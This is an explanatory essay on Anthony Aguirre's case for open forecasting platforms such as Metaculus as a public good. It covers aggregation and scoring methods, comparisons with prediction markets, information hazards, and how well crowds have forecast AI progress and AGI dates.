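# Anthony Aguirre's case for open forecasting platforms as a public good

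## How does an open forecasting platform turn many guesses into one probability?

A forecasting platform is a website where people estimate the probability of defined future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The site combines their answers and shows them a single estimate for each event. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, argues that societies would make better decisions about AI and other global risks if such estimates were a public good. A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay.

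Aguirre is a theoretical physicist, and UC Santa Cruz's *Faculty Directory* lists him as an adjunct professor. *Our people*, a page from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists him as president and CEO of that nonprofit, which is concerned with powerful technologies, especially AI. He has also used the title executive director. He founded Metaculus with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright. Silicon Flatirons' biographical page *Anthony Aguirre* gives the date as 2014, but Chevalier, who works at Metaculus, says the site launched in 2016.

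In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Aguirre said he had started Metaculus alongside FLI because anyone who wants to steer the future has to know a little about what might happen, and about what would change "if we did X and Y". He also wanted a way to find people who are good at predicting. He meant the platform to serve FLI and anyone else trying to plan ahead.

### Writing the question

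Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators choose which proposals to run and edit them until, ideally, two careful readers would agree on what counts. Under Metaculus' published general rules, "before 2030" means before midnight UTC at the start of January 1, 2030. The person who wrote the question still has to say whether "new" excludes the Apollo astronauts and whether a landing that kills the crew counts. Once forecasting opens, staff avoid changing the terms, because an edit could change the meaning of forecasts people have already made.

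In the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), Aguirre listed four marks of a good prediction. First, it should be well defined, so that afterwards everyone agrees whether it came true. It should also be probabilistic, since one listener hears "I think it will rain" as 90% and another as 51%. It should be precise, which for Aguirre means close to 0% or 100%. Finally, it should be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the things a forecaster puts at 90% should happen.

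Precision and calibration can conflict. Suppose half of 100 events will happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely. Another who says 99% or 1% every time is very precise, but if ten of those calls turn out wrong, the forecaster was badly overconfident. A third gives fifty events a 90% chance and fifty a 10% chance, and 45 of the first group and 5 of the second happen. These forecasts are both precise and calibrated, which required some knowledge of the events. Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic trader, added on the podcast that calibration is a property of a forecaster, not of a single forecast. If an event given a 90% chance doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show that the 90% was wrong.

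Metaculus has a separate format for the "if we did X" questions that Aguirre had in mind. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens. Forecasters answer these questions in pairs, such as how likely rain is tomorrow if it rains today, and how likely it is if today stays dry. Once today's weather is known, the site scores the forecast whose condition was met and annuls the other.

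### Forecasting and pooling

A forecaster answers the Moon question by setting a slider anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%, and can change the answer until the question closes. The site hides the crowd's forecast for a while after the question opens, because the first few guesses might anchor later ones. Forecasts can go stale on a question that runs for years, so by default the site withdraws each one after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it.

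The platform then computes an aggregate forecast, a single probability drawn from all the individual ones. The Brier score gives the easiest way to see why this might help. It is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Say five people give 50, 60, 70, 80 and 95%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.0025, which average 0.1085. Their mean forecast, 71%, scores 0.29² = 0.0841. The mean beats the average member by 0.0244, and 0.0244 is exactly the variance of the five forecasts, their average squared distance from 71%. In general:

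average member's score = score of the mean + variance of the forecasts

The variance does not depend on the outcome, so the gain would have been the same if the event had not happened. The average member would then have scored 0.5285 and the mean 0.5041.

This guarantee is modest. Two of the five people, those who said 80% and 95%, were more accurate than the mean, but nobody has to know in advance who those two will be to use the mean. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If all five rely on the same mistaken news report and guess 20 points too high, their mean will also be 20 points too high. Critch raised a version of this worry on the podcast. He saw little reason to expect a crowd's average on human extinction to be wise, because hardly anyone has the job of thinking about the subject for a solid hour.

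Metaculus uses a median, the middle answer, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to medians. If three people say 40, 40 and 95% and the event happens, the median scores 0.36, worse than the average member's 0.24. The advantage of a median is that one person who enters an extreme forecast barely moves it. The case for using it has to rest on its track record, which looks good. Aguirre said in 2017 that even the plain median did better than almost every individual predictor. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the platform's pooled forecast reached the 99.5th percentile of entrants in the 2023 ACX tournament, a large public contest, and the 97.7th in 2024.

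A median counts everyone's forecast equally, though, and *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who objects that this gives someone bluffing about a topic as much weight as an expert on it. Aguirre described two remedies on the podcast. One is to give more weight to people who have done better in the past. The other is to recalibrate the forecasts. When people on the site said 95%, the event happened about 80% of the time, so a platform with enough history can adjust a 95% forecast to 80%. Both remedies need a long record of past forecasts, and Aguirre told the blogger behind Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* that the method's real power comes with large numbers of people and questions.

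The site built a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, along these lines. Metaculus described it as weighting forecasters by past performance and then "extremising", which means pushing the pooled number away from 50%. This corrects for the underconfidence that tends to appear when a forecast pools people who each hold a different piece of the evidence. Turning a 95 into an 80 is a correction to individual forecasts before they are pooled, because individuals tend to be overconfident.

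Weighting the forecasts improved accuracy surprisingly little. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for the weighted aggregate and 0.108 for the simple one. In a comparison across all questions, from the discussion under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the scores were 0.122 and 0.127 respectively. Metaculus deprecated the weighted version in November 2024.

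The number on a question page today, which the site calls the Community Prediction, is a median weighted only by recency. The site takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives the forecast in place *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the ten newest forecasts have a little over 40% of the total weight, so it takes roughly ten new forecasts to shift the number much. The site excludes bots by default. It also ignores track records, so a newcomer and a ten-year veteran who both updated this morning get almost the same weight.

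The pooled number can also move when no one has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus without the recency weights, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the median falls to 50%.

### Resolution and scoring

Resolving a question means deciding, under criteria written in advance, whether the event happened. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve questions. Besides Yes and No, they can choose Ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts, or Annulled when the facts are clear but the question didn't account for them. For the questions it considers most important, Metaculus names a person or panel beforehand, called a Resolution Council, to decide the outcome.

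An ambiguous question can distort forecasts while it is still open. One question asked whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before December 31, 2022, and set the threshold at 100 soldiers. After the fighting that February, some had clearly entered, and probably more than 100, but no evidence settled the count. From then on, the question could only have resolved as Yes or Ambiguous. Since ambiguous questions aren't scored, anyone who noticed could have forecast a confident Yes at no risk, so administrators resolved it as Ambiguous instead of waiting for clearer evidence.

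When a question resolves, Metaculus scores its forecasters with a logarithmic score rather than the Brier score. The basic log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus prefers it because one of the platform's main aims is to forecast rare, consequential events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. If such an event happens, someone who gave it 1% scores −4.6 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores −6.9. Their Brier scores would be almost the same (0.98 and 0.998).

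Forecasters see the log score in two rescaled forms, the Baseline score and the Peer score. The Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes 80% can expect an average of +28 points for saying 80%, +21 for saying 90%, and −34 for saying 99%. The Peer score compares each person's log score with everyone else's on the same question, and the Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

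Both scores are averages over the whole time a question was due to stay open, and time without a forecast counts as zero. If an astronaut lands in 2028, the remaining days to the end of 2029 also count as zero, even for people who got it right. That feels unfair, but if the average covered only the days the question was actually open, forecasters could game it. The question can end early only with a Yes, so they could forecast nearly 100% at the start, knowing that an early end would give those days more weight, and drop to their real opinion later.

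Forecasters compete for leaderboard places, medals and, in some tournaments, money. A forecaster's share of a tournament's prize pool is normally proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores. Individual contests can have other rules. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* offered $10,000 and ranked people only on their forecasts as of January 17, so later updates could not help them win.

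### How a prediction market differs

A prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, trades contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 71 cents, the market's probability is about 71%. Traders make money by disagreeing with the price and being right, so they have no reason to trade when they think the price is correct. On Metaculus, a person who agrees with the crowd can still earn a good Baseline score by forecasting early and keeping the forecast up to date.

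Traders can also bet more when they are more confident, which is what the critic of medians wanted. But Entropic Thoughts' *First Impressions of Metaculus* points out that few people have enough money, or enough appetite for risk, to push a price all the way to what they believe, so a trade mostly shows whether the trader thinks the price is too low or too high. On a forecasting platform, forecasters can enter their probability directly.

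The same writer's main complaint about markets is that traders lose money by sharing what they know. Many Metaculus tournaments, by contrast, pay prizes for informative comments as well as for accuracy. But in 2017, in the comments under the Slate Star Codex post, Aguirre conceded that although Metaculus had a cooperative tone, its actual incentives ran against sharing information. Peer scores, which were introduced later, keep some of that problem. They sum to zero, so a forecaster whose tip improves a rival's forecast ends up with a lower score.

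A platform's clearest advantage over a market is that it can hide the crowd's forecast until people have given their own. Aguirre noted in the same thread that a market always has a standing price, which traders can't ignore. Metaculus hides its aggregate at the start of each question, and for much longer in many tournaments, because forecasters could earn a decent score by copying it. In 2017 it went further and hid its more carefully computed aggregate until a question had closed, so that people would not simply follow it.

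### What "open" covers

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus for free and make forecasts. Metaculus also publishes its track record, so outsiders can check whether the events it put at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Its code has been public since October 2024. Chevalier explained that the team had rewritten the whole site, partly to make this possible, and Metaculus invited outsiders to audit and criticise the result. The company had hesitated to release the code, and its chief executive recalled concerns in a Metaculus post about security and about exploits that would let some forecasters game the system. He added that the company might still sell proprietary products to businesses.

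Because the code is public, anyone can recompute the median forecast. Moderators and administrators still decide which questions appear on the platform and how they resolve.

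## Why does Aguirre think forecasts should be public?

Aguirre has made his case in an essay, some interviews and a few blog comments over about ten years. Almost all of the premises are his own, but the step that connects them to the economics of public goods is a reconstruction. Metaculus as a company describes its purpose in its own words.

### From a decision to a number

In *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, Aguirre (2016) thinks nearly every decision contains a prediction. For example, anyone deciding whether to jump over a ravine or climb down into it is predicting how each option would turn out, mostly without noticing and mostly with decent accuracy. On the 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast, he added that if people and societies got better at predicting, they should be able to choose a wiser path.

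People are much worse at intuitively judging small chances of enormous harm than dangers like ravines, and experts often won't give a number. In an invented dialogue in Aguirre's essay, a scientist worries that rapid warming could set off a runaway greenhouse effect and turn Earth into Venus. An expert replies that this isn't very likely. The scientist asks whether the chance is 0.0001%, 1% or 10%, and the expert repeats that it really isn't very likely.

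The expert's words are consistent with all three probabilities. If the disaster killed all of the about eight billion people alive, the expected deaths (the probability times the number who would die) would be 8,000, 80 million and 800 million respectively. So the expert's words don't help anyone decide how much to spend on preventing the disaster, or whether the money would do more good against nuclear accidents, engineered viruses or AI. Aguirre told Filan in 2025 that even the difference between 1% and 10% is huge, and that people who don't think in probabilities tend to miss it.

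The number also has to be calibrated. Insurers can't tell which drivers will crash, but they can set sensible premiums because they know how often drivers crash. Aguirre complained that pundits, and even experts, mostly offer predictions whose calibration is poor or unknown. Jacqueline Ronson reported in *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming* that he blames complacency about AI on a lack of credible predictions.

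### Splitting a large risk into steps

Nobody can look up how often the United States gets into a nuclear war. Aguirre's answer was to list the routes by which one might start, break each route into steps, and put a probability on every step. His example began with protests in Estonia. He gave no probabilities, so the ones below are invented:

1. Ethnic Russians hold significant protests in Estonia within five years: 20%.
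2. If they do, NATO significantly increases its forces there: 50%.
3. If both of those happen, at least ten demonstrators die: 20%.
4. If all of that happens, the violence escalates into a military conflict: 10%.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 0.2% chance of a conventional conflict by this one route. Aguirre ended his list with "Etc." because reaching nuclear war takes further steps. The total risk is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes, provided that no two overlap.

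The multiplication works only if each probability assumes that every earlier step has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a military conflict in Estonia a 1% chance over the next five years. Using that 1% instead of 10% for the last step would make the answer ten times too low, because the 1% averages over all possible futures, including the many in which nobody protests. Aguirre's own wording is slightly off, because his third question assumes the protests but not the NATO build-up. If people would die only in futures where the build-up had also happened, a 20% chance of deaths given protests becomes 40% given protests and a build-up, and the total doubles to 0.4%.

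Errors multiply too. If every step is twice as high as it should be, the product is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times too high, and if every step is half what it should be, the product is one-sixteenth of the correct value. Random errors do less damage. If each step is equally likely to be doubled or halved, there is a 3/8 chance that the four errors cancel exactly, a 1/2 chance that the product is off by a factor of 4, and a 1/8 chance that it is off by a factor of 16. But a crowd that overrates the danger from Russia will probably err in the same direction at every step.

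Aguirre compared the result to an ancient map, full of mistakes and blank areas, and wrote that "a flawed map is much better than no map". Whether it is better depends on the decision. The dialogue's "not very likely" covered a range whose top was 100,000 times its bottom. An estimate of 0.2% that might be off by a factor of 16 either way covers 0.0125% to 3.2%, a range whose top is 256 times its bottom. Suppose the conflict would cost $1 trillion and some measure would halve its probability. The measure is then worth between about $60 million and $16 billion. If it costs $20 million, the estimate is good enough to justify it. If it costs $5 billion, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it is worthwhile, and someone who treated the 0.2% as exact would reject it with more confidence than the evidence allows.

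The later steps on the map are also hard to check. A platform annuls a conditional forecast when its condition isn't met, and with the invented numbers, the condition for the fourth step is met only 2% of the time. In a thousand chains like this one, the platform could score the final step in only about twenty, and about two of those would end in conflict. Forecasts of the early steps would build up a track record fairly quickly, while forecasts of the step from violence to war would stay close to guesswork.

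Aguirre seems to know how hard this is. Defending a contest he had helped to design, which asked people to imagine futures with AGI, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (as aaguirre) that assigning accurate probabilities among such scenarios is "very, very difficult". By 2025 he was emphasizing the list of steps more than the final probability. He told Filan that turning a worry into concrete questions is valuable almost regardless of how the questions turn out. In the Estonian case, a defence ministry that ignored every percentage would still have learned which events to watch for.

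### Finding the people who forecast well

Aguirre doesn't think subject experts are enough to produce good forecasts. He knows a lot about black holes from his research. But he said on the podcast that someone who knew nothing about them, but had counted how citations usually grow, would predict the number of citations for a new black hole paper better than he would. On Metaculus, he had seen people who knew a tremendous amount about a subject but were terrible at making predictions about it.

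Aguirre's evidence that forecasting is a skill came from a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and especially from the programme's Good Judgment Project team, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He concluded that forecasting ability is trainable, identifiable and persistent, and that combined forecasts can be well calibrated even on complicated geopolitical events. He said Metaculus' data also showed persistence, since people who had done well up to some date did better than others afterwards.

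That later check is essential because a big crowd will include people who were merely lucky. If 10,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about ten would get every one right, and only testing them on new questions would show that they had been guessing. The IARPA evidence is also mostly about events that were months away, so it gives weaker support for forecasts about the middle of the century.

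Aguirre argued that finding good forecasters takes a large crowd. If one forecaster in a hundred is really good, a crowd of 10,000 contains a hundred of them, while a single recruit is 99% likely not to be one. He told the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who blogs as Bee (2016), that FLI could have hired researchers to make its forecasts, but he wanted to try a platform. In his 2017 statement to Slate Star Codex, he said that a single company or investor gets little from crowdsourcing "because you don't really have a crowd", unless the company is big enough to make its employees take part.

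Aguirre gave another reason for scale in the same statement. Nobody can tell what an analyst's 70% forecast for a one-off event is based on, but on a platform with thousands of resolved questions, a 70% forecast is based on the site's record with all the other events it gave a 70% chance.

Aguirre expects crowds of human forecasters to become less necessary. Spencer Greenberg (2025) asked him in the podcast episode *AI* why prediction markets had proved less useful than people hoped. He said this was partly because decisions often need many very specific forecasts quickly. He expected AI systems about as accurate as Metaculus to supply these "very soon", if they weren't doing so already, and eventually to replace what the platform currently does.

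Even without AI, the argument so far shows only that organisations should share forecasters. A consortium of banks could hire 10,000 forecasters and keep a careful track record without publishing any forecasts. Aguirre needs a separate reason for making the forecasts public.

### Why publish the answers?

Economists have a standard argument for making forecasts public, which fits what Aguirre says although the wording is not his. A thousand hospitals can read the same pandemic forecast without using it up. Suppose it costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $5,000 to each hospital. Together they would gain $5 million, but no hospital would pay the $100,000 alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay and then read the forecast for free. This is called free riding, and it can mean that nobody produces the forecast.

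A forecast is a public good only if someone decides to publish it, because the producer could put it behind a paywall instead. But a paywall wastes some of the forecast's value. If access cost $500, a village clinic that valued the forecast at $50 would go without it, even though letting the clinic see it would cost nothing.

Aguirre meant Metaculus for questions that no existing mechanism already answers. On the podcast, he told listeners to consult the stock market about a company's value and NASA about eclipses. The benefit of answering the remaining questions is often spread so thinly that no one buyer has a reason to pay, as the theory of free riding would predict. He told Bee that on many questions even one prediction from the right person could be useful, and that he wanted the site to be a "central clearing-house for predictions".

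Publishing forecasts also lets outsiders see who has been right. In 2016, Aguirre said the best outcome he could imagine was something on the scale of Wikipedia or Quora, where people would earn the credibility to speak about the future by showing that they could predict it. He said public discourse had nothing like that. A private forecasting service can also track accuracy, but its clients have to trust the results it reports.

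Metaculus' official language came later and from someone else. In September 2022 its chief executive at the time, Gaia Dempsey, announced that Metaculus had become a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. She gave its mission as building "epistemic infrastructure" to help the global community understand, predict and navigate the world's most important challenges. The new charter contained three commitments:

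- to foster the growth and learning of the forecasting community and of forecasting researchers;
- to support organisations that serve the public good by informing their decisions;
- to increase public access to information about forecasts of public interest.

Dempsey said the company would report on these commitments every year, and she listed "Providing Forecasts as a Public Service" among the ways it was already meeting them. By then the site had collected more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions. The commitments are looser than Aguirre's clearing-house, because a company can increase public access and still sell some of its forecasts privately.

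In 2025 Aguirre gave another reason for publishing forecasts when he described Metaculus to Greenberg as "a little bit of a Wikipedia of the future" and a source of common knowledge about controversial things. Common knowledge, in the strict sense, is what everyone knows and everyone knows that everyone else knows. Two officials who privately think a war has a 30% chance may each assume that the other thinks it is 5%, and plan accordingly. If both have seen the same published forecast of 30%, and each knows that the other has seen it, they can start their argument from that number. A secret forecast can't create common knowledge, however accurate it is, and neither can two AI systems that answer two people separately.

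For that to work, people have to accept the source. Aguirre argued that once a question is well defined, almost nobody will find a better forecast elsewhere, and that doubters can test this by competing against the site. On the forum, though, he acknowledged that Metaculus users overlap heavily with the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes AI risk seriously. He saw this as a strength, because most of the top forecasters would know the arguments. A sceptic about AI risk could reasonably answer that the site shows what one community believes.

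### Couldn't prediction markets do this?

Anyone can read prediction market prices for free, and traders bear the cost of producing them. In 2007 the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that such markets could substantially improve public and private decisions. People now trade billions of dollars on these markets each month, so perhaps they will provide this public good without any special effort.

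Dan Schwarz tested this hope in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Schwarz built Google's current internal prediction market, was later chief technology officer of Metaculus, and now runs FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company. He examined about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. Roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi was on sports, and over 80% on Polymarket was on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. He filtered out categories he considered useless, then sorted the remaining 6,797 markets, which might be informative, by the kind of benefit people had expected.

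| Expected benefit | Markets | Money traded | What Schwarz found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Useful, above all for wars |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% of the money was on US interest rates, which futures markets already forecast |
| Planning around policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | Tariff markets were informative; a few headline questions took most of the money |
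| Holding leaders to account | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds of the money was on the Epstein files |
| Producing new information | A few dozen, on AI | $25 million | Questions too poor to guide a decision |

Schwarz found that risk markets are useful for monitoring known dangers but not for detecting new ones, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders to produce a meaningful price. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which averaged only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they did. Schwarz had learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020, early enough to cancel a trip that would have left him stranded.

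Markets with more money traded were also not reliably more accurate. More trading went with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but Schwarz found no significant relationship in shorter ones, which made up about three-quarters of the sample. He told Clara Collier in *Behind the scenes*, an interview about the essay, that he had set out to learn whether the promised public goods had arrived, and that the answer was "no".

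He categorised the markets using his own judgement of what is useful. For example, he removed Kalshi's climate and weather section, so his counts may leave out some markets that a farmer or an insurer would value. He also sells a competing product. Still, sports and cryptocurrency make up such large shares that reclassifying a few thousand markets would hardly change the overall result.

The law may leave other gaps. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* lists war, terrorism and assassination among the subjects on which US rules bar contracts. In practice, the rules evidently don't block all such contracts. Schwarz counted 199 conflict markets that resolve daily or weekly, and Kalshi offers many sports bets even though gaming is on the same list.

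So markets supply part of the good on their own, mainly on wars and tariffs, where bettors and the public care about the same events. On other subjects, the questions depend on what interests bettors. A platform can ask about an obscure disease because it doesn't need anyone to stake money on the answer, but a market could do the same if someone paid for it. Robin Hanson, an economist and longtime advocate of prediction markets, suggested in the Slate Star Codex comments that organisations subsidise markets on questions they need answered. He doubted that many people want to make predictions just to be scored. Schwarz's findings support paying for neglected questions, but don't show whether the money should go to a platform or a market.

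Schwarz's view of Metaculus gives Aguirre's case only limited support. Schwarz thinks the platform is probably more accurate than the prediction markets, although its questions are so much harder that he can't prove it. But he also wrote in Asterisk that its thousands of well-calibrated forecasts have had "minimal institutional impact". He thinks the main obstacle is getting forecasts to the people who could use them, and publishing a forecast does only part of that.

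### Forecasts that might be dangerous to publish

Aguirre raised the other objection himself. He said on the 2017 podcast that when Metaculus began adding questions about AI, the team wondered what would happen if the site succeeded. If it convinced him that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was very likely within ten years, he would want to think through how governments and companies would react before "shouting that information from the rooftops". He called such a forecast an information hazard, meaning information that can do harm by spreading. He didn't spell out the harm, but an obvious one is a race in which each government speeds up because it expects the others to. He thought more information was generally better, but not always when everybody had it.

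Critch proposed releasing such a forecast in stages. The forecaster should first tell three trusted people who reason well about extinction risks, and ask them what the consequences might be and whom to tell next. The forecast then goes to more people gradually, much as a software company gives a risky new feature to a few users before releasing it to everyone. Critch wanted people to do this even with ideas that were probably harmless, because if a hundred people each release something with an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will cause it.

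He also warned against assuming that nobody else will reach the same conclusion. Around 2010, friends of his were sure that no one in government would recognise the importance of superintelligence within the decade, but Barack Obama then discussed it in an interview. Keeping a forecast secret gains little time if other people are about to make the same one, and meanwhile the public knows less than the companies and governments most likely to race.

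Staged disclosure suits a small team with a secret, but it fits an open platform badly. An alarming forecast there develops in public as hundreds of people update their predictions, so nobody gets the finished number first and can choose whom to tell. The main decision comes earlier, when moderators decide whether to run the question. They could also hide the aggregate while a few people review it, but then a small group would know something about the future that everyone else didn't, which a public platform is supposed to end. Metaculus went ahead with AI questions anyway, and in the 2022 post announcing its new charter, Dempsey said the company was building a team dedicated to forecasting AI.

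## How well do these platforms forecast AI?

Aguirre told Greenberg in 2025 that almost nobody would find a better forecast than the one on Metaculus, except possibly people with inside knowledge. He also said that nobody knows exactly how accurate the site's AI forecasts will be. Both statements can be true, because even the best available forecast can be close to useless, as it is for the weather six months from now.

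Comparing Metaculus with rival forecasters on the same questions at the same time would show whether anyone does better. A test of whether its forecasts are any good would compare them with simple rules, such as always saying 50% or assuming that a trend continues.

### Does anyone beat the crowd?

Few individuals beat the platform's pooled forecast, which finished ahead of more than 97% of entrants in the two ACX tournaments. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of human and AI forecasters organised by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), provides similar evidence. Forecasters there can see the current market price on some questions, so they could tie with the market by copying it. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the scores, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it.

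Small teams of selected forecasters can do better than Metaculus's free Community Prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), discusses Metaculus results in which the platform's group of top forecasters, called Pros, score well above the Community Prediction. So an organisation that hires the Pros can probably get a better forecast. Aguirre's claim is more convincing for ordinary readers, whose alternative is their own opinion.

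### The record on AI questions

Metaculus's simple aggregate has averaged a Brier score of about 0.127 across all subjects, but it has done worse on AI. While it was still running the weighted aggregate, Metaculus reviewed 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The simple aggregate scored 0.207, averaged over the time each question was open, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. An earlier analysis had put the figure at 0.237, and critics called the forecasts near chance. Metaculus replied that this analysis covered only a small subset of its AI questions.

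A calibrated forecaster who gives events a probability *p* can expect a score of *p* × (1 − *p*). Such a forecaster would score about 0.127 by sorting events into one group with an 85% chance and another with a 15% chance. The groups would be 71% and 29% for a score of 0.207, and 61% and 39% for 0.237. So the crowd knew something about AI, but less than it knew about the site's questions in general.

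Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder. It also simulated a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right, which still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by chance. Sixty-four questions are too few to distinguish a calibrated crowd from a somewhat miscalibrated one.

The review also covered 88 questions about quantities and dates. Metaculus scored each one as a long series of yes-or-no questions (will the value be below 10, below 11, and so on) and averaged their Brier scores. The simple aggregate got 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. That is a bigger improvement than on the review's yes-or-no questions, but an even spread is easy to beat because it ignores past values. For example, it gives a benchmark score the same chance of collapsing as of rising slightly, even though last year's score makes a collapse less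 likely.

The weighted aggregate scored 0.182 on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.207 for the other forecast. That gain was much larger than its gain across the whole site, but it did slightly worse on quantities and dates (0.103). Metaculus later dropped the weighted aggregate, so the forecast readers see today is closer to the one that scored 0.207.

These results are weak evidence of how well the platforms forecast AGI. The review mixed questions about AI capabilities with others about funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus cautioned that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. The review also included only resolved questions. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve in the 2020s only if the answer is yes, so an early review leaves out long-range questions unless the event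 happened quickly.

In an earlier outside review, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, the forecaster Charles Dillon checked whether the crowd's forecasts consistently erred in one direction. He collected 259 AI questions and took the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. He found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred, but didn't consider it conclusive.

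### The AGI date

Metaculus' best-known AI forecast is a date for AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on August 23, 2020. A copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, a prediction market site, has the same criteria. A single AI system must be able to:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio files with judges who ask difficult questions to expose the machine;
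- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

Metaculus also has an easier version, which opened in January 2020. Metaculus (2020) lists its author as "Anthony", presumably Aguirre. Its tests include the maths section of the SAT and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042 and, about a year later, to January 2026. By the middle of 2026, the median was September 2027.

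The harder question has moved back and forth since early 2025. The figure for March 2026 comes from a copy saved by Longterm Wiki.

| When | Median | Middle half of the pooled forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 4, 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| Late 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | | Longterm Wiki |
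| Mid-2026 | November 8, 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |
| Late 2026 | April 15, 2030 | | Metaculus |

The median forecast for AGI's arrival moved more than three years later, then returned to within eleven days of where it started. The crowd's view had still changed, because time had passed. In February 2025, it gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive before October 10, 2026. If forecasters had learned only that this hadn't happened, they would have ruled out that 25%, and the new median would have been the old 62.5% mark (25 plus half of the remaining 75), which lies somewhere between 2030 and 2038. Something else must have moved the median back to April 2030.

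Faster AI progress is the obvious explanation for the shift in the forecast date, but the group of forecasters may also have changed. The question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and has about 1,900 now. If all 1,900 forecasts still count, the site's recency weights give the newest 100 about 70% of the total weight, so the date may mostly reflect the views of the people who updated most recently.

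The criteria can also come to differ from what readers mean by AGI. Sometimes the criteria themselves change. Metaculus must have added the APPS test after the question opened, because Hendrycks and colleagues didn't publish APPS until 2021. More often, the wording stays the same while the idea of AGI changes. Aguirre told Greenberg that today's systems are already general, in some ways more so than people. He now prefers to read AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", which adds the ability to act without human oversight. Of the four tests, only the model car test requires much of that ability.

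Under these rules, an AI that could run a company wouldn't count if it couldn't control a robot arm, and passing all four tests might not mean an AI could run a company. Someone also has to demonstrate the system, and a company may have little reason to train its AI to pose as a human for two hours. If forecasters decide that robots will lag, or that nobody will bother with the Turing test, the median moves later even if they still expect AI to transform office work just as soon. Separate forecasts for each test would show which one was delaying the overall date.

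### What forecasters missed in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has checked another group's AI forecasts against what happened. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, who had proven records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the experts and superforecasters had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

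| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so the superforecasters probably made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts. Multiplying their probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, but that calculation wrongly assumes the results were independent.

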